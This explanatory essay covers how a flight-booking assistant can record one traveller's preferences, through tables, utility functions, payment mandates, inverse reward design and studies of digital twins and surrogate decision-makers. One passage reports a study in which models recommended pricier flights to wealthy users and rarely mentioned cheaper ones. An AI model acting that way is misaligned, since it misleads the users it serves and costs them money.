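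The assistant should pick examples that would expose a mistake. For Ana's work trips, a good test is to compare a one-stop day flight with a direct overnight flight at the same fare, since their order depends entirely on the weights. If the assistant says which one it would book and she disagrees, at least one weight is wrong. A direct day flight with an aisle seat would be a poor test because Ana would accept it under almost any version of the table.

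Examples won't reveal an exception unless at least one of them involves it, so the assistant can also list the parts of the note that it didn't use. Ana would see "because I can't sleep in a seat" and "unless I'd have to get up before five" on that list, and could say whether they matter.

### Payment mandates

An assistant that will spend Ana's money also needs a record of what she has authorized. Written instructions alone may not restrain it enough. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), models recommended flights to users who asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose flights that cost $336 on average for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users. Models rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available. An explicit price limit brought the gap between wealthy and low-income users close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A limit is therefore safer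 if an ordinary program enforces it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a format for such limits. Work on the specification continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of *mandate*, which are signed records of what a buyer has authorized. A Checkout Mandate concerns the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate concerns the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be *closed*, covering one specific purchase, or *open*, listing constraints within which an agent may buy while the buyer is away.

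AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the constraints an open mandate can contain. For Ana's flights, they could be used like this:

| Mandate | Constraint | Use for a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | the airlines and websites where the assistant may buy |
| Checkout | Line items | identifiers of the acceptable tickets, and how many to buy |
| Payment | Amount range | the highest fare, and optionally the lowest |
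| Payment | Recurrence and budget | how often the assistant may pay, and how much in total |
| Payment | Allowed payees, payment instruments and payment services | who may receive the money, from which card and through which company |
| Payment | Execution date | the earliest and latest dates for the payment |
| Payment | Reference | a link to the matching Checkout Mandate |

The text in these fields consists of labels, such as a merchant's name, a product's title or a description of a payment card. Neither mandate has a field for the buyer's request in her own words. An earlier version of AP2 had one in its Intent Mandate, which could contain the agent's understanding of the buyer's prompt in natural language. In one AP2 example, the description is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and the fields for merchants and product numbers are empty. Ordinary code can't check whether shoes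 are cool, but under the current version it must check every constraint, and a constraint it doesn't recognise counts as failed.

This makes the mandate reliable as a limit, but it doesn't protect Ana from translation errors. The specification doesn't say how the agent should work out what she wants, but the agent must repeat back what it thinks she has asked it to buy. She then sees the mandate on a screen that no language model controls and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. Her confirmation proves only that she approved the constraints, which may not match her note. The units could also cause errors, because the documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so that 20000 means $200, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50.

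A mandate divides tickets into those the assistant may buy and those it may not, but it doesn't rank the permitted ones, so it isn't a model of Ana's preferences. If her mandate lists both a direct day flight and a one-stop overnight flight, the assistant may buy either. The mandate can include her conditional seat preference only by listing each acceptable combination, such as an aisle seat on the noon flight and a window seat on the night flight. According to the documentation, enforcing the constraints limits the damage even when an agent chooses badly. To choose well, the assistant still needs a table, a utility function or the note.

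### When the note and the table disagree

Storing Ana's note beside the table takes almost no space, and there is some evidence that it improves predictions. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared records of users' past interactions, text profiles of their preferences, and tables that a language model derived from those profiles. For users with little history, the text predicted preferences much better than a standard method that relies on the choices of similar users. The tables retained most of the text's predictive power, and combining all three worked best. It is unclear from the abstract whether the profiles described real or simulated people.

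Keeping the note also lets the assistant rebuild the table when a developer adds an attribute or a better model comes out. Huang and colleagues' language-model bidding agents likewise keep the full conversation transcript alongside the list of values.

But two records can contradict each other. Ana may correct a row without changing her note, edit the note and forget to update the table, or never notice that the model misread her note.

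The spending limit she signed should prevail over the note. The note may give the assistant a reason to hold back, for example if the mandate permits a 6 a.m. flight she would hate, but it should never allow the assistant to spend more than she authorized.

When records of Ana's preferences conflict, the assistant should follow what she said or confirmed most recently. If she corrected a row last week, that correction outranks a note from last year. But her note outranks a row that is only the model's unconfirmed interpretation of it. To apply this rule, the assistant must store each row's source and date, and whether Ana has confirmed it.

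Somebody has to interpret the note to discover a conflict with the table. If a language model can overrule the table whenever it reads the note differently, Ana loses the consistency the table was supposed to provide. The language model should therefore be able to report a conflict but not settle it alone. If the ticket is nonrefundable, the assistant should ask Ana before buying it. If she can change the ticket cheaply, the assistant can follow the table and tell her about the conflict. Once she answers, it should update both the note and the table.

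## How each representation handles choices it was not made for

Tests of how well an assistant predicts someone usually use choices that resemble the ones it learned from. Ellis and Huang, for example, made most of their new lotteries by slightly changing the old ones. Ana's assistant will eventually find an offer that she didn't have in mind when she wrote her note, and how well it handles that offer will depend a good deal on the kind of record it keeps.

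### Four grades of novelty

| What is new | Example for Ana | What the assistant lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The combination | a one-stop overnight flight with an aisle seat, which she has never booked | nothing, if the record has the right conditions |
| A value outside the known range | a 19-hour layover, when her longest so far was three hours | evidence of how fast her dislike of waiting grows |
| An attribute | a bed | any row or number for it |
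| The kind of decision | an airline's offer of $400 to give up her seat and fly the next day | anything comparable, and perhaps the authority to decide |

CP-nets and utility functions routinely handle new combinations of attributes. When they fail, the usual cause is a wrong assumption about which attributes interact.

A value outside the known range is riskier for a utility function. Suppose the assistant has learned from layovers of one to three hours that each hour costs Ana $15. If the function applies the same rate to a 19-hour layover, it puts the cost at $285. But if such a wait also means a hotel room and a lost day of work, the true cost might be $600, and an assistant that accepted the layover to save $300 would leave her $300 worse off. A program can catch this mistake if it stores the lowest and highest values from which each rate was learned. A CP-net that only ranks shorter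 layovers above longer ones avoids the mistake because it assigns no dollar cost to the wait, but this also means it can't weigh the wait against the fare.

When a choice involves a new attribute, there is no stored range to check. For a new kind of decision, having everything in dollars can make things worse. Ana's utility function can include the airline's $400 but has no entry for missing Tuesday's meeting, so the assistant may count the money and ignore the meeting.

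The regret from a bad choice matters, but so does whether the assistant could tell that its representation was not made for that choice, because an assistant that knows it is guessing can ask first. The worst case is when the assistant calculates zero regret but the actual regret is large.

### The sleeper train

The assistant finds two ways to get Ana to a work meeting at the same price. One is a day flight with one stop and an aisle seat. The other is a direct sleeper train with a private cabin.

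To use the CP-net, the assistant first has to represent the train as a direct overnight trip, which ranks below every direct day flight. The available flight has a stop, so the network doesn't rank either option above the other, and the assistant has a reason to ask. This is partly luck, because the network would treat a night in an airline seat the same way as a night on the train, and if the flight had been direct, the assistant would have booked it without asking.

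The utility function gives the flight 70 + 10 = $80. The train gets $50 for being direct and nothing for travelling overnight or for the bed, so the assistant books the flight and calculates a regret of zero. But suppose Ana values flying by day at $70 only because she would lose sleep flying at night. She would lose none in a bed, so the train is worth 50 + 70 = $120 to her, and booking the flight leaves her $40 worse off. More questions of the usual kind wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise value for a day flight.

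Her past choices contain nothing like a sleeper train. She paid $30 and then $60 extra to fly by day, and refused to pay $90. Someone who hates travelling at night would choose like that, and so would someone who can't sleep sitting up. All her night trips were in a seat, so a longer list of flights wouldn't show which explanation is right. A language model given the list might still predict that a bed makes a difference, based on training data about people in general.

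Only Ana's note distinguishes them, because she wrote that she flies by day for work "because I can't sleep in a seat". That reason favors the train. The tables record day travel as something she wants for itself, when for her it is a means of arriving rested. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this sort of confusion can lead to very bad results in at least one simple example, where an agent can reach a valuable goal or stay at a stepping stone that is worth nothing in itself. If the stated objective gives the stepping stone even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent that scores best on that objective stays at the stepping stone forever.

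A reason can mislead too. Suppose the railway also sells a cheaper berth in a compartment with three strangers. Ana wouldn't sleep there, but she has never taken a sleeper train, so she didn't think to mention it. A language model that applies her reason would book this berth because it is a bed at a lower price. The utility function avoids this mistake only because it undervalues all night travel. Her reason applies to more choices than a row in a table does, but it covers only the considerations she had in mind when she wrote it.

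### How much a missing attribute can cost

Ana's $40 is a modest loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain assumptions an objective with missing attributes can leave the principal worse off without limit. They assume that:

- the person cares about several attributes, and more of any of them is better for her;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point she can have more of one only by giving up some of another;
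- the stated objective includes some of the attributes but not all, and more of any included attribute raises the score;
- the assistant goes on raising the score towards the highest possible value.

Suppose the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight from Melbourne cares about two attributes, money saved and time not spent waiting. Every extra hour of layover cuts the fare by $10, and waiting h hours is as bad for the traveller as losing h² dollars. The net benefit of waiting h hours is then 10h − h² dollars.

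| Hours of waiting | Fare saved | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 24 | $240 | $576 | −$336 |
| 48 | $480 | $2,304 | −$1,824 |

The objective "save money" always favours the next row down. The general argument goes like this:

1. Pick any level of benefit, such as zero, and consider all the possible outcomes that are at least that good for the person.
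2. One of these outcomes has the highest score on the stated objective. Here it is the ten-hour layover, which saves $100.
3. From there, the assistant can give up a little of the missing attribute and get more of a stated one. An eleventh hour saves another $10.
4. The new outcome scores higher than every outcome in step 1, so it can't be one of them. The traveller's net benefit is now −$11.
5. An assistant that keeps raising the score must therefore end up below the chosen level. The same argument works for any level, however low.

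Step 2 requires the outcomes in step 1 to form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Step 3 requires that the missing attribute can keep falling. If both conditions are met, the result holds for any search method the assistant uses.

The first five hours of waiting make the traveller better off, so the objective would look sound in a trial with a few ordinary flights. The harm would appear only once the assistant searched more widely. A CP-net with a row for the fare but none for the layover has the same fault, because a forward sweep also picks the lowest fare.

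The theorem doesn't apply if the benefits of the stated attribute keep pace with the costs. If each hour of waiting cost the traveller a steady $5 and saved $10, even a very long layover would be worthwhile. The theorem also doesn't apply if the assistant stops early or if the attributes don't compete, for example if the cheapest flights also had the shortest layovers.

For flights, the most important exception is a limit on how bad the missing attribute can get. If nobody sells a layover of more than 24 hours, the traveller can't lose more than $336. The loss is also limited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, where a system that recommends content affects four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. The total benefit is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Fully optimizing just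 two of them gives about 7.1 for each and zero for the others, a total of about 14.1. So the theorem is no reason to expect unlimited harm from a booking assistant, but it does explain why a better search can lead to a worse result when the objective is incomplete.

### Reading an objective as evidence

An assistant can treat a stated objective as evidence of what the person wants, rather than as a complete description of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach, and interprets the objective in light of the situations the person had in mind when writing it.

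In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava because there is none where she expects the robot to work. Penalizing lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour in those places, so the robot can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds it driving through lava.

In symbols, let w be a possible set of true preferences, w̃ the stated objective and M the situations its author had in mind. Then

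P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where φ̃ describes the behaviour that w̃ leads to in M, so that w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour is according to w. A larger β means more trust in the author's skill at stating objectives, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other objectives would have done. A set of preferences is thus probable to the extent that the stated objective would have served it well in the situations the author was thinking of.

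Ana made her table with flights in mind. On flights, disliking night travel and being unable to sleep in a seat lead to the same bookings, so the $70 in her table supports both explanations equally. If they were equally likely to begin with, the sleeper train is equally likely to be worth $50 to her, if she dislikes night travel, or $120, if she can't sleep in a seat. The average is $85, compared with $80 for the flight.

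Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot draw a sample of possible objectives and choose the route with the best worst case, rather than the best average. In grid simulations, a robot that took its objective literally often drove through lava, while theirs mostly avoided it. Their robot also did well when two sensors that had always agreed during design disagreed about lava, going to a target that both recognized.

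The method did much worse when a program first sorted each patch of ground into the known types. The robot then had to interpret its objective through those labels instead of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to tell where the objective was unreliable. An assistant that labels the sleeper train "overnight" before considering the bed may have a similar problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. An equally cautious assistant would book Ana's flight, because the train might be worth only $50 to her. The researchers suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask. Here, the assistant could ask Ana whether a bed solves the problem. If she says yes, it can book the train, worth $120 to her, and if she says no, it can book the flight, worth $80. The average is $100, which is $15 more than the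 assistant could expect without asking. That gain is well above the $5 that a question costs her.

Her reason changes the calculation. If it makes lost sleep 86% likely to be the explanation, as in the example of the evening flight, the train is worth about $110 on average and her answer only about $4, so the assistant would book the train without asking. But neither explanation includes a dislike of sharing a compartment, so the same calculation would also lead the assistant to book the berth among strangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't work well unless the possibilities it includes are close to the truth in at least one case.

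Ana could help by writing separate notes for flights, trains and hotels. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines objectives that designers write independently for different environments and treats each as a separate observation. This method made the designers' work easier and improved the results.

### Copies of individuals

A longer record might cover more unforeseen choices. Researchers have tested this by giving language models a lot of information about a person and asking the models to answer new questions as that person would.

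Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each, on everything from their life stories to their views on society. The participants also took surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the model gave the person's own answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, with those answers left out of its information:

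| What the prediction used | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best copies achieve about 92% of people's own consistency, but giving the most common answer already achieves 75%. A short self-description did not improve on that baseline, although those descriptions covered people's backgrounds and personalities, whereas Ana's note covers the choices her assistant has to make. Length mattered less than one might expect, as the match rate was still 67.1% with a random 80% of the interview removed.

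The economic games involved a different kind of choice, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and the extra information didn't help predict it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The copies played more rationally than people do, and Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money is at stake. They also warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth conducting to predict someone's exercise habits.

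In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested new situations more directly. They built copies from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and luxury goods. An exact match with the person's own answer scored 1, and an answer one point away on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The copies averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

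The full information did help the copies tell people apart. The correlation between their answers and people's own was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without much gain in accuracy. Suppose two similar people answer 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. A model with more information might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off each time. Getting the order right may be useful to a company looking for likely buyers, but Ana's assistant serves one person, so its prediction needs to be close to her answer.

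The two studies reached opposite results on whether such copies are closer to the person or to the model's defaults. In Peng and colleagues' study, the copies' answers were closer to those of a generic model with no personal information. Park and colleagues' richest copies agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. Park and colleagues used a newer model, but they also asked standard survey questions instead of presenting new scenarios. Peng and colleagues got no better results with several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, so the unfamiliar questions probably account for part of the difference.

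*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error while giving answers close to a typical person's. A developer who wants to know whether Ana's record helps with new offers should therefore run the same test without it.

### Living wills

People have long written instructions for decisions they can't foresee in detail. A living will, or *advance directive*, records which medical treatments someone wants if they become unable to decide. When the directive doesn't cover a decision, a relative or other *surrogate* often has to predict what the patient would have chosen.

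Surrogates are not very good at predicting patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates separately answered questions about imagined illnesses. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

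A crude rule can predict a patient's treatment choices as well as someone who knows the patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, derived such a rule from opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and not otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios. As with the copies of individuals, personal knowledge added little to knowing what most people want.

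*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) tested whether written directives help surrogates predict patients' wishes. The study randomly assigned 401 patients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate they had chosen, to five groups. In one group, the surrogates had no directive. In the other four, the surrogate read a directive based either on specific scenarios or on the patient's values, and either discussed it with the patient or didn't. The surrogates then predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. None of the four approaches significantly improved the predictions for any treatment or any illness.

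A directive based on scenarios is a little like the rows of Ana's table, and one based on values is like the reason in her note. Neither helped the surrogates, which is discouraging. But the parallel is loose, because most surrogates were spouses or children who had known the patient for decades, and a few pages may have told them little they didn't already know. An assistant knows nothing about Ana until it has a record, so it has more to gain from one.

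Later evidence does not rule out a modest benefit from conversation. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* reports a small Portuguese trial with 58 patient-surrogate pairs. Agreement improved on 8 of 12 questions after the discussion and on 3 of 12 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An older study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that surrogates were considerably more accurate if they had already discussed the patient's preferences. But families that have such conversations may differ in other ways, and the randomized trials have mostly found little or no effect.

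Discussing a patient's wishes may increase a surrogate's confidence more than their knowledge. In Ditto and colleagues' trial, discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient's wishes better, but it didn't improve the surrogate's predictions. According to *I Wish I Knew*, the only apparent effect of such discussions is that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know. That effect would make an assistant worse, because it needs to notice when it doesn't know.

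High agreement can also hide a failure on unfamiliar decisions. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted 96% of patients' choices between a standard stroke drug and no treatment, because almost everyone wanted the drug. When the choice was between the drug and joining an adaptive trial, a newer type of medical study, they did no better than chance.

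### What the assistant can do

Relatives deciding for an unconscious patient can't ask her. Ana's assistant usually can, provided that it notices when it should.

The assistant should look for attributes missing from the table before it fits an offer into it, because the table would record the sleeper train as just another overnight trip. A program can compare the listing's fields with the attributes in the record and flag values outside the known range. A language model can then read the full description for details that someone writing about flights probably didn't consider, such as a bed or a shared compartment. Most listings contain many such details, and Ana would soon stop reading the assistant's questions if it asked about all of them, so it should flag only those that could change the choice. A bed could raise the train from $50 to $120, past the flight's $80, but the colour of the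 cabin almost certainly wouldn't affect the choice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for missing attributes. The first is for the assistant to leave unchanged everything the objective doesn't mention, so that any rise in the score is a real improvement. For Ana's travel, the assistant would choose trips that resemble her earlier ones in every respect her record leaves out. This would have ruled out the long layover from Melbourne, but it would also rule out the sleeper train. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also admit that it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

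The second remedy is for the person to revise the objective as the assistant works. This isn't safe if the assistant might sacrifice a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in a stated one. The best guarantee then is to switch it off at once. But if the assistant wastes nothing, the person can name the attributes that currently matter most to her, let it make a small change, and revise the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each small step then makes her better off, until she cares equally about the attributes she would have to choose between. In their model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

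The guarantee holds only if the assistant doesn't change things faster than the person can react. Buying a nonrefundable ticket is one large step, so the assistant should prefer steps it can undo. Suppose the railway charges $6 extra for a refundable berth. If the two explanations are equally likely, reserving the berth and asking Ana is worth $100 − $6 − $5 = $89 on average, compared with $85 for booking the train outright. This assumes that the flight will still be available when she answers. If it sells out first, she can get a refund for the berth but can no longer choose the flight.

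The assistant should let Ana decide on the $400 offer, however good it looks in dollars, because only she knows whether the meeting can move. For the train, it can tell her that the cabin is private and has a bed, and ask whether that removes her objection to travelling at night for work. If she says yes, it should record that her answer covers only private cabins on trains, because she hasn't said anything about shared cabins or flat beds on planes.

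If the assistant can't reach her before the fares expire, the familiar day flight is the safer choice. By the figures above, it costs her at most $40, while nobody has estimated how bad a sleepless night among strangers would be for her before a sales meeting.
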